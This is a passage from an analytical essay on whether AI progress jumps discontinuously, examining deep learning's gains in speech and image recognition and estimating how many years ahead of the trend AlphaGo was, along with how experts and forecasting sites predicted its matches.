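In an email that Grace also printed, Davis explained that an almost trivial method often works surprisingly well. For example, a program that assumes a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right about 75–80% of the time. Moderate effort brings a noticeable improvement, and large amounts of data and statistical analysis bring a bit more. After that, researchers can only do more of the same, with diminishing returns. In 1979, a graduate student's program extracted facts from news stories with about 40% accuracy. Davis thought the best systems decades later had accuracy in the mid-60s, though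 he warned that the two figures were not comparable.

Davis's evidence was mostly his impression of language research, and he said he didn't systematically track the numbers. He accepted that startling improvements sometimes happen, citing Hinton's recent success in image recognition.

In January 2012, Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, suggested that programs for transcribing conversations were approaching a limit at a word error rate of 20–50%. Conversation is hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and leave sentences unfinished. Research on broadcast news, an easier task, was also discouraging. In two studies, each tenfold increase in training data had reduced the error rate by only about as many percentage points as the previous one. Extrapolations based on Moore's earlier work suggested that a perfect transcript would take between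 600,000 and 10 million hours of training data, or roughly 70 to 1,100 years of continuous speech.

### Deep networks and telephone conversations

Five months earlier, three Microsoft researchers had already reported an error rate below Moore's range. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, August 2011) reported a word error rate of 18.5% on recorded telephone calls. Moore may also have been thinking of harder recordings, such as meetings, so this result doesn't strictly contradict him.

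A speech recognizer of the time had several parts. The acoustic model estimated how well each short slice of sound matched the sounds of the language, usually with a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to recorded speech. A hidden Markov model tracked the order and timing of the sounds, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow each other. Seide and colleagues replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model. The error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

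This comparison measures the effect of the new part well, but not how much the field's best result improved. Both versions processed each recording only once and didn't adjust to individual speakers. A full system with those refinements would probably have done better than 27.4% even with Gaussian mixtures, so the improvement over the best existing system was probably smaller than a third. Without a series of earlier results from the same setup, the gain also can't be converted into years of progress.

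Specialists had some warning of the 2011 result, because networks of the same design had already cut errors by 16% on an earlier task. By November 2012, the gains had spread beyond one laboratory. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared view of four research groups that had replaced Gaussian mixtures with deep networks. The networks did better on a variety of speech tests, in some cases by a large margin.

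Progress then continued in smaller steps. Researchers often used a test from 2000 with two sets of telephone calls, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and family talk. IBM's best error rate on Switchboard fell from about 10.4% to 8.0% in 2015 and to 6.6% in 2016. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 18.5% from 2011, which was measured on a different set of calls.

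In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers. To measure human performance for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) used a transcription company to which Microsoft already sent recordings every week. They added the test calls to one week's recordings without saying what they were for. One person transcribed each call, and a second listened and corrected mistakes. The transcribers made errors on 5.9% of words in Switchboard and 11.3% in CallHome. In the paper's revised version of February 2017, the system's error rates are 5.8% and 11.0%.

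The paper also gives results for simpler versions of the system, which show how many separate improvements it needed:

| Version | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|
| Plain deep network | 13.4% |
| The same, adjusted to each speaker's voice | 11.5% |
| The same, with training that favours the correct sequence of words | 10.2% |
| Convolutional network with both additions | 8.6% |
| The same, with neural networks as part of the language model | 6.6% |
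| Combination of several networks | 5.8% |

None of these steps removed more than a quarter of the remaining errors, but together they removed more than half. Even if the first deep networks produced a jump in speech recognition, the progress from there to the claim of human parity came from many modest improvements. This is close to what Hanson expected of innovation in general.

The claim of human parity in speech recognition was premature. In March 2017, IBM researchers reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that their transcribers made errors on only 5.1% of words in Switchboard and 6.8% in CallHome. They concluded that programs had not yet reached human level on Switchboard, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". They also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, so programs could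 learn their particular ways of speaking.

Microsoft and IBM had given their human transcribers different tasks. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) notes that IBM's transcribers listened more times and heard each remark in context. Microsoft's new system had an error rate of 5.1%, the same as that of IBM's transcribers. Another Microsoft paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), called the human error rate "a moving target".

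At the end of 2016, researchers had only Microsoft's measurement of human performance, but they didn't need it to see that Moore's forecast was badly wrong. Moore had suggested that error rates would level off somewhere between 20% and 50%. Within five years, programs were well below 20% even on the harder CallHome recordings, although steady improvement could have lowered the error rate that far.

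### A general method or enough hardware

These gains have two common explanations. One is that researchers had found a general method, which broke through plateaus in several fields at about the same time. If so, the results support the generality claim, that AI's ability across many kinds of task can jump. The other is that old ideas finally had enough computing power and data. Both could be partly true. If hardware and data were the main cause, people could partly predict the next gains from trends in chips and datasets, whereas a new general method would be much harder to predict.

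The timing of the gains suggests that they came from a general method. Deep networks produced large gains in speech in 2011 and in images in 2012, although the two fields had previously relied on different hand-designed techniques. Two of the networks in Microsoft's 2016 speech system also followed image-recognition designs that had done very well in the ImageNet contests of 2014 and 2015. A researcher who improved image recognition could therefore help speech recognition without intending to.

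The results of AlexNet's rivals are further evidence that the method mattered. The rivals had the same training photographs, and at least one team had used graphics processors before. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team trained an older kind of program on a graphics processor, and its classification error was 31.0%. Hardware and data were therefore not enough by themselves. In 2012, AlexNet made about 37% fewer errors than the best program of the older kind, with the same data. This also counts against Hanson's recollection that no reasonable overall design did much better than another.

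Much of the other evidence points to hardware and data. LeCun explains AlexNet's success this way in his email, and Xiong and colleagues write that the basic structures of their networks had been well known for a long time. Their acoustic models would have taken many weeks or even months to train on a single graphics processor. Spreading the work over several processors and servers cut this to one to three weeks, which they say made the project feasible. Convolutional networks had also worked well on handwritten digits long before 2012. Until ImageNet, researchers had no large public contest in which to show what the same approach could do with ordinary photographs, so the timing of the contest may explain some of the apparent suddenness.

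Microsoft's results allow a rough comparison of the effects of better network design and more data. Training its convolutional network on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300 reduced the error rate on Switchboard from 10.0% to 8.6%. Replacing a plain deep network with the convolutional one, on the same data, reduced it from 10.2% to 8.6%. The better design thus reduced errors about as much as nearly seven times the data did. But both networks used deep learning, so the comparison can't show how Gaussian mixtures would have done with the same resources.

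A review of performance trends that appeared online in January 2017 found that deep learning had produced discontinuous improvements in image and speech recognition, but no clear improvement on the earlier trend in language tasks with long performance records. Programs had become steadily better at answering multiple-choice analogy questions without using deep learning. Researchers began using neural networks in 2014 to choose the sentence that answers a question, but scores on that task didn't jump. The best program for recognizing paraphrases didn't use neural networks.

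The evidence from translation was less clear. In 2016, Google introduced a neural translation system that people rated much higher than the old one, but there was no obvious break in the usual automatic score, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human version. The author took this as a reason to doubt either the improvement or the score, and speculated that deep learning might be especially suited to images and sound.

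The author also wrote at first that progress in image recognition was slowing, but later corrected this. The ImageNet results had improved roughly steadily on a logarithmic scale from 2010 to 2016, apart from a discontinuity in 2012. The contest winners' scores suggest a slightly different description, because the proportional gain in 2012 was no larger than the gains in 2014 and 2015. The data include only one yearly step before AlexNet, which is too little to show which description is better.

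The review's findings limit how much the early results can show about general ability. Gains in two fields go beyond what the task claim requires, but image and speech recognition are both forms of perception, and the generality claim predicts simultaneous gains across much less similar tasks. Researchers also had to build and train a separate system for each task. The evidence available in 2016 best supports the view that deep learning was a broadly useful method whose advantages depended on recent hardware and large datasets, and that nobody yet knew how far beyond perception those advantages would extend.

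People who watched only the winning ImageNet scores had no warning of AlexNet, because the 2010 and 2011 winners were a different kind of program. The earlier evidence came from deep networks on other tests. Seide and colleagues published their speech result fourteen months before AlexNet won. In the summer of 2012, Google researchers reported that a large neural network had labelled images from 20,000 ImageNet categories with 15.8% accuracy, a 70% improvement on the previous best. So weaker or narrower systems were visible beforehand, as the incremental premise predicts, but most of the computer-vision researchers LeCun described were still surprised.

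## How large a jump AlphaGo was

AlphaGo extended deep learning from images and sound to a game that requires planning. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can check every possible continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind dealt with this. One neural network picked out the moves worth considering. Another estimated who was winning, so the program could judge a position without following every line of play to the end.

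### How AlphaGo chose its moves

The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. Training adjusted the network's weights to raise the probability of the moves the players had chosen. On new positions, the network's most probable move matched the human player's choice 57.0% of the time.

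A copy of the policy network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. This stage took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), whereas learning from the human games had taken about three weeks.

The value network estimates which player will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on the human games, it memorized the results of particular games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training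 positions and 0.234 on new ones.

AlphaGo used the networks to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations branch by branch. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* ÷ (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.30 and another 0.10, and neither has produced good or bad results yet. AlphaGo tries the likelier move first. After two tries, that move's bonus has fallen to a third of its starting value and equals the other move's bonus, so the choice between them starts to depend on their results.

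When a simulation reaches a position the search has not explored, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a much faster but cruder move-picker plays the game to the end for both sides, like the playouts in earlier Go programs. AlphaGo averages the two results and updates *Q* for every move along the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

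AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained on human games, which worked better in the search than the stronger copy trained further by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to look for a single best one.

### Results and ratings

DeepMind tested AlphaGo against five other programs, with about five seconds of thinking time per move. Crazy Stone and Zen were the strongest commercial programs, and Pachi and Fuego were the strongest open-source ones. The fifth, GnuGo, used older search methods. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games.

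A larger version of AlphaGo, running on many machines, played Fan Hui from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which had shorter time limits. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

Under the Elo formula, a rating gap equals 400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses), so AlphaGo's 494 wins and one loss imply a lead of about 1,080 points. This estimate depends heavily on the single loss. With two losses the gap would have been about 960 points, with four about 840, and with none the formula would have given no finite answer. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 780 to 1,720 points. Some of the 495 games were also against GnuGo, which was so weak that beating it provides almost no evidence about AlphaGo's lead over the best programs.

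Silver and colleagues also estimated a separate rating for each program, using the results of all the games together:

| Player | CPUs (ordinary processors) | GPUs | Elo rating | Highest KGS grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | |
| Fan Hui | | | 2,908 | |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | 6 dan |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 | 6 dan |
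| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 | 2 dan |
| Fuego | 16 | 0 | 1,148 | |
| GnuGo | 1 | 0 | 431 | 5 kyu (below dan level) |

By these ratings, AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone on a single machine and 1,211 points ahead on many.

### From ratings to years

Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year, so measuring AlphaGo's jump in years requires converting Elo points into stones. Silver and colleagues equated one amateur dan on KGS with about 230 Elo points, and one dan is usually worth about one stone.

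Their own handicap games suggest a smaller figure. Crazy Stone's rating rose by 597 points when it received four handicap stones. Under the tournament's rules, this was equivalent to three free moves, or about 199 points each. For Pachi the same handicap was worth only 458 points, or about 153 per move. The choice of conversion changes the answer considerably:

| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at 230 points per stone | Years at 199 | Years at 153 |
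|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 961 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Many machines | 1,211 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

The time since the previous record still has to be subtracted from these figures. The tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which suggests subtracting less than a year, or somewhat more if the best programs had already been equally strong for some time. After the subtraction, every figure is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

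The handicap games also give a more direct estimate, because they don't require converting such a large rating gap. On a single machine, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone three free moves and still won 77% of the games. A fourth free move, worth about 200 rating points, would have made the games roughly even, so this version was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. The larger version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which puts it about five stones ahead of Crazy Stone. Based on the ratings, AlphaGo should have won 89% of the handicap games against Crazy Stone, so the ratings probably exaggerate its lead a little. The best estimate for October 2015 therefore seems to be four or five years of progress, before subtracting the elapsed time.

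A conversion based on human grades gives a much smaller jump. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, last updated in February 2016, treats a 1-dan professional as equal to a 6⅓-dan amateur and each further professional grade as a third of a stone. Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, would then be only two-thirds of a stone above a 6-dan program such as Crazy Stone. In Silver and colleagues' ratings, he is 979 points above it, or more than four stones. The website's conversion is probably the less reliable of the two, because it applies one scale to grades from many countries and servers, which the website warns differ considerably. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui shows only that it was at least about as strong as him.

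The jump looks larger if it includes AlphaGo's improvement before it played Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match, the researcher Miles Brundage put the level needed to match Lee at around 3,500 points. Winning 4–1 against a player at that level implies a rating of about 3,740, which is 7.9 years of progress beyond Crazy Stone if a stone is worth 230 points, or 11.8 years if it is worth 153. But five games are very weak evidence, compatible with AlphaGo being anywhere from about 160 points weaker than Lee to over 900 points stronger. On the website's scale, a 9-dan professional like Lee is only three stones above a 6-dan amateur.

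### Adjusting for hardware

Brundage had proposed in *Modeling progress in AI* (2015) that measures of AI progress should account for hardware and human effort. Applying this to AlphaGo, he accepted that its win over Fan Hui was impressive, but thought people should be at least slightly less impressed given the hardware, data and effort behind it.

The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage could not find a rival program that used more than about 36 CPUs, although one did use GPUs. He also looked at AlphaGo's rating on the least powerful hardware in DeepMind's tests, which had 48 CPUs and one GPU. That rating was 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or roughly one year of progress instead of four or five.

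This comparison is weaker than it looks. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, to 2,738, while going from two GPUs to eight added only 152. The one-GPU version was probably held back because both networks had to share a single chip. It also had only two seconds per move, whereas Crazy Stone earned its rating with five. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was about three and a half stones ahead of Crazy Stone.

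AlphaGo had most of its lead even when running on one well-equipped machine. The largest cluster version used 40 times as many CPUs and 35 times as many GPUs, but was only 278 Elo points stronger, or slightly more than one stone.

A comparison that adjusts AlphaGo's results for hardware should also adjust the earlier trend. Grace estimated that better software had contributed only about half a stone a year, and that each doubling of computation added roughly 100 points.

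If a GPU does as much useful work as ten CPUs, which is only a rough guess, the hardware that beat Fan Hui was equivalent to 2,962 CPUs, or 93 times what Crazy Stone used. That is about 6.5 doublings, which account for about 650 of the 1,211 points. The remaining 560 or so points equal 2.4 stones, which would have taken 4.9 years at half a stone a year. If a GPU is worth fifty CPUs, the remainder is 1.7 stones, or 3.3 years. Adjusting for hardware more than halves the gain in stones but reduces the estimate in years by much less, because the old trend also depended on hardware.

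This calculation covers only the computers AlphaGo used while playing, and no adjustment for that hardware removes the advantage it gained from training. Even the version with one GPU used networks that DeepMind had trained on 50 GPUs for about four weeks, not counting the time needed to generate the self-play positions.

### What the networks added

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with some of its parts removed, on a single machine at five seconds per move:

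| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |

Without either network, AlphaGo was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it had more CPUs. Adding the policy network raised its rating by 959 points, and then adding the value network raised it by another 474. Each network's share of the gain depends on which is added first, but together they added 1,433 points on the same machine, much more than moving to the cluster did.

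The contributions of the networks and the hardware are still hard to separate, since the version without networks did not use the GPUs. AlphaGo's designers also had to choose networks that ran fast enough. One larger setup predicted human moves more accurately and beat the match version in 69% of games when neither used search. With search, it won only 5%, because it took more than eleven times as long to evaluate each position. On much faster computers, the more accurate setup might have been the better choice.

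Go programs had depended on the right combination of method and hardware before AlphaGo. According to computer-go.info, faster processors helped them little between about 2000 and 2006. Faster hardware began to help more when programmers adopted a form of tree search that could run on many processors at once. This fits Hanson's suggestion that some algorithms help only once enough computing power is available, and it means that no single figure can give hardware's share of AlphaGo's success.

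Silver and colleagues wrote that, even without search, AlphaGo's networks played as well as state-of-the-art programs that simulated thousands of games. Their main evidence was that the policy network improved by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi without looking ahead. If the networks were that strong on their own, hardware clearly did not account for all of AlphaGo's strength.

Pachi was the best open-source program, but it ranked four grades below the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen on KGS. Playing without search, the policy network trained on human games won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The self-play version beat that network slightly more than 80% of the time, which suggests that its rating was around 1,760, below both commercial programs. The networks alone therefore matched good search programs, but probably not the best ones.

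Brundage went further and wrote that AlphaGo outperformed every existing system even without tree search. The version that did this lacked only the playouts. It still used tree search, with the value network evaluating positions, and beat Crazy Stone in 74% of their games. That result suggests the value network was important, but does not show that AlphaGo could outperform other systems without search.

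### Data, effort and expertise

The effect of data is harder to estimate. Brundage thought that AlphaGo's collection of KGS games might have helped it, but he had not yet checked what data other programs used. Earlier neural networks for Go had also learned to imitate human moves from game records. The 30 million self-play positions were a more distinctive advantage, but DeepMind produced them with its own computers, so adjusting for data would partly repeat the adjustment for hardware.

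Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, far more than he knew of behind any earlier Go program. He compared the effort to large projects such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He concluded that AlphaGo represented the state of the art for large teams with enormous computers, while Crazy Stone represented it for small teams with modest ones.

The old trend came from small teams, so it was a poor basis for predicting what a large team would achieve with AlphaGo. Forecasts could miss another jump for the same reason, because a company can assemble a large team without telling anyone.

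Brundage also questioned how general the method was. David Silver and Aja Huang, who led the project, knew computer Go well, and their knowledge shaped the design and training. AlphaGo's playouts also used hand-written features of the game. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing program for Atari video games to Go unchanged and got the same result. But he accepted that ideas developed for one game, such as the value network, might be useful elsewhere.

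### The neural Go programs before AlphaGo

Go programs used deep networks before AlphaGo. According to computer-go.info, Go programmers became interested in them in late 2014. Two research papers followed at conferences in 2015. In one, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a network that predicted 44.4% of expert moves and won 12% of its games against Fuego without search. In the other, a network by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver won 11% of its games against the slightly stronger Pachi.

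The second paper's four authors all later worked on AlphaGo, so DeepMind's interest in Go was not entirely secret. Their network won 11% of its games against Pachi, which puts it about 360 Elo points below that program. AlphaGo's self-play network won 85%, which puts it about 300 points above. If Pachi was equally strong in both tests, DeepMind's networks had gained about 660 points, or nearly three stones, before DeepMind added any search. Outsiders could see the start of this progress but not how quickly it continued.

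Facebook's program darkforest was a clearer public sign. Only one or two people worked on it. By January 2016, its best version, darkfmcts3, had a solid 5-dan grade on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. The largest configuration used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on a single machine, though far fewer CPUs. It was still weaker than Crazy Stone, which AlphaGo could beat after giving it four handicap stones. Neural networks and many GPUs were therefore not enough to reach AlphaGo's level. DeepMind's better networks and larger team must have accounted for much of the gap.

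An experimental version of Zen, Zen19X, also briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui three months earlier, so this does not change how far ahead AlphaGo was at the time. But DeepMind did not announce that win until late January. People who learned of AlphaGo then may already have known of a program one grade stronger than Crazy Stone, which would make the jump they saw about a year smaller.

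The gains by darkforest and Zen19X suggest that Go was already entering a period of faster progress, much as image recognition did in 2012. AlphaGo was several stones ahead of the other neural programs, so this faster progress across the field cannot explain all of its lead. Still, several groups were adding deep networks to Go programs around the same time, so some of the improvement would probably have come within a few years without DeepMind.

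### A calculation that AI Impacts planned

After 2016, AI Impacts put Go on a list of cases to check for discontinuities. Sempere quoted the entry in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The entry called Go a "particularly important" case and proposed measuring the jump in Elo rating after adjusting for hardware.

AI Impacts does not appear to have completed this study. Its 2020 investigation covered chess and image recognition, but not Go. Six months later, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) examined how long programs took to go from beginner to superhuman play, which is a different question. By March 2021, the list in AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) no longer mentioned Go, though it still included a more general proposal to measure how much of the progress in some area of AI came from hardware.

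DeepMind's results don't include the test games needed for a proper hardware adjustment. Brundage had suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's, or comparing AlphaGo with darkfmcts3 on equal hardware. Without such games, the hardware-adjusted estimate of three to five years depends on assumptions about how many CPUs a GPU is equivalent to and whether older programs would have kept gaining 100 points per doubling.

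## What experts had forecast for Go and for AI

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away. AlphaGo was four or five years ahead of the trend, but that doesn't show whether experts had actually forecast this, because even an event that arrives exactly on trend can surprise forecasters.

Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to ask experts about the future of computer Go. The evidence is a handful of remarks and extrapolations, several of which became public only after people knew the result.

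### Forecasts from before the Fan Hui announcement

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | A program beats the best humans | About 2017 | May 2014 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Programs become superhuman | 2015 | March 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | A program beats a professional without a handicap | About 2024 | May 2014 |
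| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | A program beats the world champion | About 2024 | 2014 |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Programs become superhuman | 2020 at the latest | March 2016 |
| Kenneth Regan | Before the Lee Sedol match | Humans lose their lead | 2030 or later | March 2016 |

Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, gave the best-known forecast. In *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a Wired article, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years", but added that he didn't like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic.

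At the time, professionals gave the best programs a four-stone handicap. At the usual improvement of one stone a year, the programs would have caught up around 2018, earlier than Coulom forecast.

Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given much the same estimate in 2007. He was nearly right about the date, but he favoured alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which rely on playouts, would play a significant role in beating the best humans. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) had more faith in that approach, and suggested in *Go-bot, Go* that programs might use randomness to finally master the game.

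Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". He may have counted each professional grade as a full step, which would put the champion about ten grades above the best programs. But professional grades are closer together than amateur ones. On computer-go.info's scale, Lee Sedol was only three stones above a program like Crazy Stone, so at one stone a year programs would have reached his level around 2018. DeepMind's ratings and Brundage's estimate of 3,500 points for Lee put the gap at seven to ten stones, which gives a date between 2022 and 2025. The same trend therefore gave dates up to seven years apart, depending on how the gap was measured.

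In 2011, Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and expected them to overtake humans in four years. Brundage counted this forecast as one year off. Programs' grades on the KGS server then rose more slowly for a few years, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in early 2015, shortly before AlphaGo.

Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, admitted in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) that he had expected Go "to last at least to 2030". He wrote this when AlphaGo was already two games ahead of Lee. More than a year earlier, he had extrapolated his "Moore's Law of Games", which implied a long wait, but had warned readers not to rely on it.

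At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked Bowling, who had helped to essentially solve a form of poker by computer, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage and others had also written on Twitter and elsewhere, well before the Fan Hui announcement, that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified.

Brundage concluded that the claims of a ten-year wait rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Experts did disagree, as he says, but his own examples have a similar weakness, because he reported Bowling's answer only after the Fan Hui result, when people had more reason to remember the optimists. He also argued that quantitative forecasts generally beat intuitive ones, and that the few extrapolations for Go "weren't that far off". That is true of Yamashita's, but Bostrom's was off by eight years, and the one Regan distrusted seems to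 have done worse still.

### Signs that people discounted

Go players had seen the beginnings of AlphaGo's approach. In January 2016, Go forum member Uberdude (2016) recalled that the forum had discussed DeepMind's earlier paper on neural networks around the end of 2014. The paper's network predicted about 55% of expert moves, but some members questioned what this meant for its playing strength. Their doubt was reasonable, because a network can match most of an expert's moves and still lose because of a few terrible ones, and DeepMind had not yet shown how much search would add.

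A reader of a blog that reprinted part of *The Mystery of Go* came even closer to AlphaGo's method. In May 2014, he asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. AlphaGo was later trained in large part this way, but he said the approach would not match the best existing programs.

### The announcement in January 2016

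The forecasting website Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities, has a rare record of forecasts from before and after the announcement that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Its question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the estimate rose from 30% before the match to 90% afterwards. But AlphaGo had won the match ten weeks before the question opened, so the 30% shows what users thought before the win was announced. The estimate stayed below 100% partly because users disagreed about whether the match was official enough to count.

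The 30% forecast also covered only 2016. If users thought a win was equally likely in each later year, they expected one in about three years on average, far sooner than Coulom's ten. The announcement clearly surprised them, but they had not thought of a win as remote.

Go players seem to have been more surprised. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, told Nature that the general feeling had been that computers would need "another 10 years or so". Both he and Fan had expected Fan to win. A vice president of the Korean Go association said players had thought computers would need a few generations to catch up.

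### Forecasts for the Lee Sedol match

From late January, forecasters knew that AlphaGo had beaten a 2-dan professional in October, so they only had to judge whether it could improve enough by March to beat one of the best players in the world.

Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, which reprints Nature's article of 27 January, shows how much informed people disagreed. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, would have bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that still lacked experience, but thought it might reach the top within a year or two. He noted that Deep Blue had needed eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating the world champion. Lee Sedol thought the program was slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve.

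Forecasters on Good Judgment Open also leaned towards AlphaGo. The site's question, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), opened on 2 February and attracted 571 forecasters. Their combined estimate was fairly stable from early February and stood at 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game. Metaculus users gave AlphaGo a 64% chance. The final figure on the Good Judgment Open page is 98%, but the question closed after AlphaGo had won two games, so this figure is little evidence of how foreseeable the result was.

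Some superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, disagreed with the crowd. In the comments on Good Judgment Open, one of them gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning and later lowered it to 5%. He ranked this among his five most confident forecasts out of about fifty. He relied on the history of chess, in which computers took nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov. He also trusted a professional commentator who thought AlphaGo mistimed its moves and would level off in strength unless it played more games against top professionals.

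Part of his reasoning supports a higher figure. He thought Fan would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two of his ten games against AlphaGo. Taken at face value, these proportions imply that AlphaGo was only about 140 Elo points below Lee and had about a 17% chance of winning a five-game match without improving. However, he suspected that Fan had underperformed, which would make the true gap between AlphaGo and Lee larger.

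Another user argued more convincingly that DeepMind could have scheduled the match for April or May, and would hardly have chosen March and offered a million-dollar prize if it thought its chances were only 5%. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. But only DeepMind could test the current program against the October version, so its choice of date was one of the few public clues to how much AlphaGo had improved.

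Brundage used a similar argument the day before the match, citing the apparent confidence of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. He also extrapolated the relationship between hardware and rating in DeepMind's tests to about five minutes of thinking per move. This gave a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, without any improvement in the software. The extrapolation assumed that extra computation would keep helping as much as before, which was doubtful because the gains had already shrunk beyond two GPUs. But it was also conservative, because it left out DeepMind's ongoing improvements to the program. Before the match, SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* listed some possible improvements, such as adding a library of openings or training the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million.

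DeepMind wrote afterwards, in a statement that History of Information reproduces, that the 4–1 result had surprised everyone, including DeepMind itself. This need not contradict its earlier confidence, since it could have expected to win and still been surprised by the margin.

There is less evidence from betting markets. In February, a second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open, who gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, knew of no oddsmaker taking bets. He admitted that his 8% was partly "playing the game" because the site scores its users, so the figure may not be a sincere probability.

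People then overcorrected. Lee won the fourth game, but after he lost the first two, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* had put his chance of winning at least one more at 25%, or about 9% per game if the games were independent.

### Yudkowsky's lost bet

Yudkowsky, the main defender of the abrupt premise, bet on Lee against AlphaGo. In a January 2017 comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), he wrote that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, including this one, and lost both. He wrote that he had been "betting with the GJP superforecasters", meaning those of the Good Judgment Project. He presumably already knew about Fan Hui's defeat when he bet, since the match with Lee became public only in late January 2016.

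Yudkowsky later presented the loss as evidence for his side of the dispute with Hanson. Responding to AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version from 2017, he wrote that he had lost money because "reality held a more extreme position than I did." The argument has some force, because a person who expects AI to jump and still underestimates it has probably not adjusted his forecast to suit his theory. But the bet concerned one match, and he could have lost it because AlphaGo jumped, because it improved steadily from an already high level, or because he had misjudged how strong it was in October.

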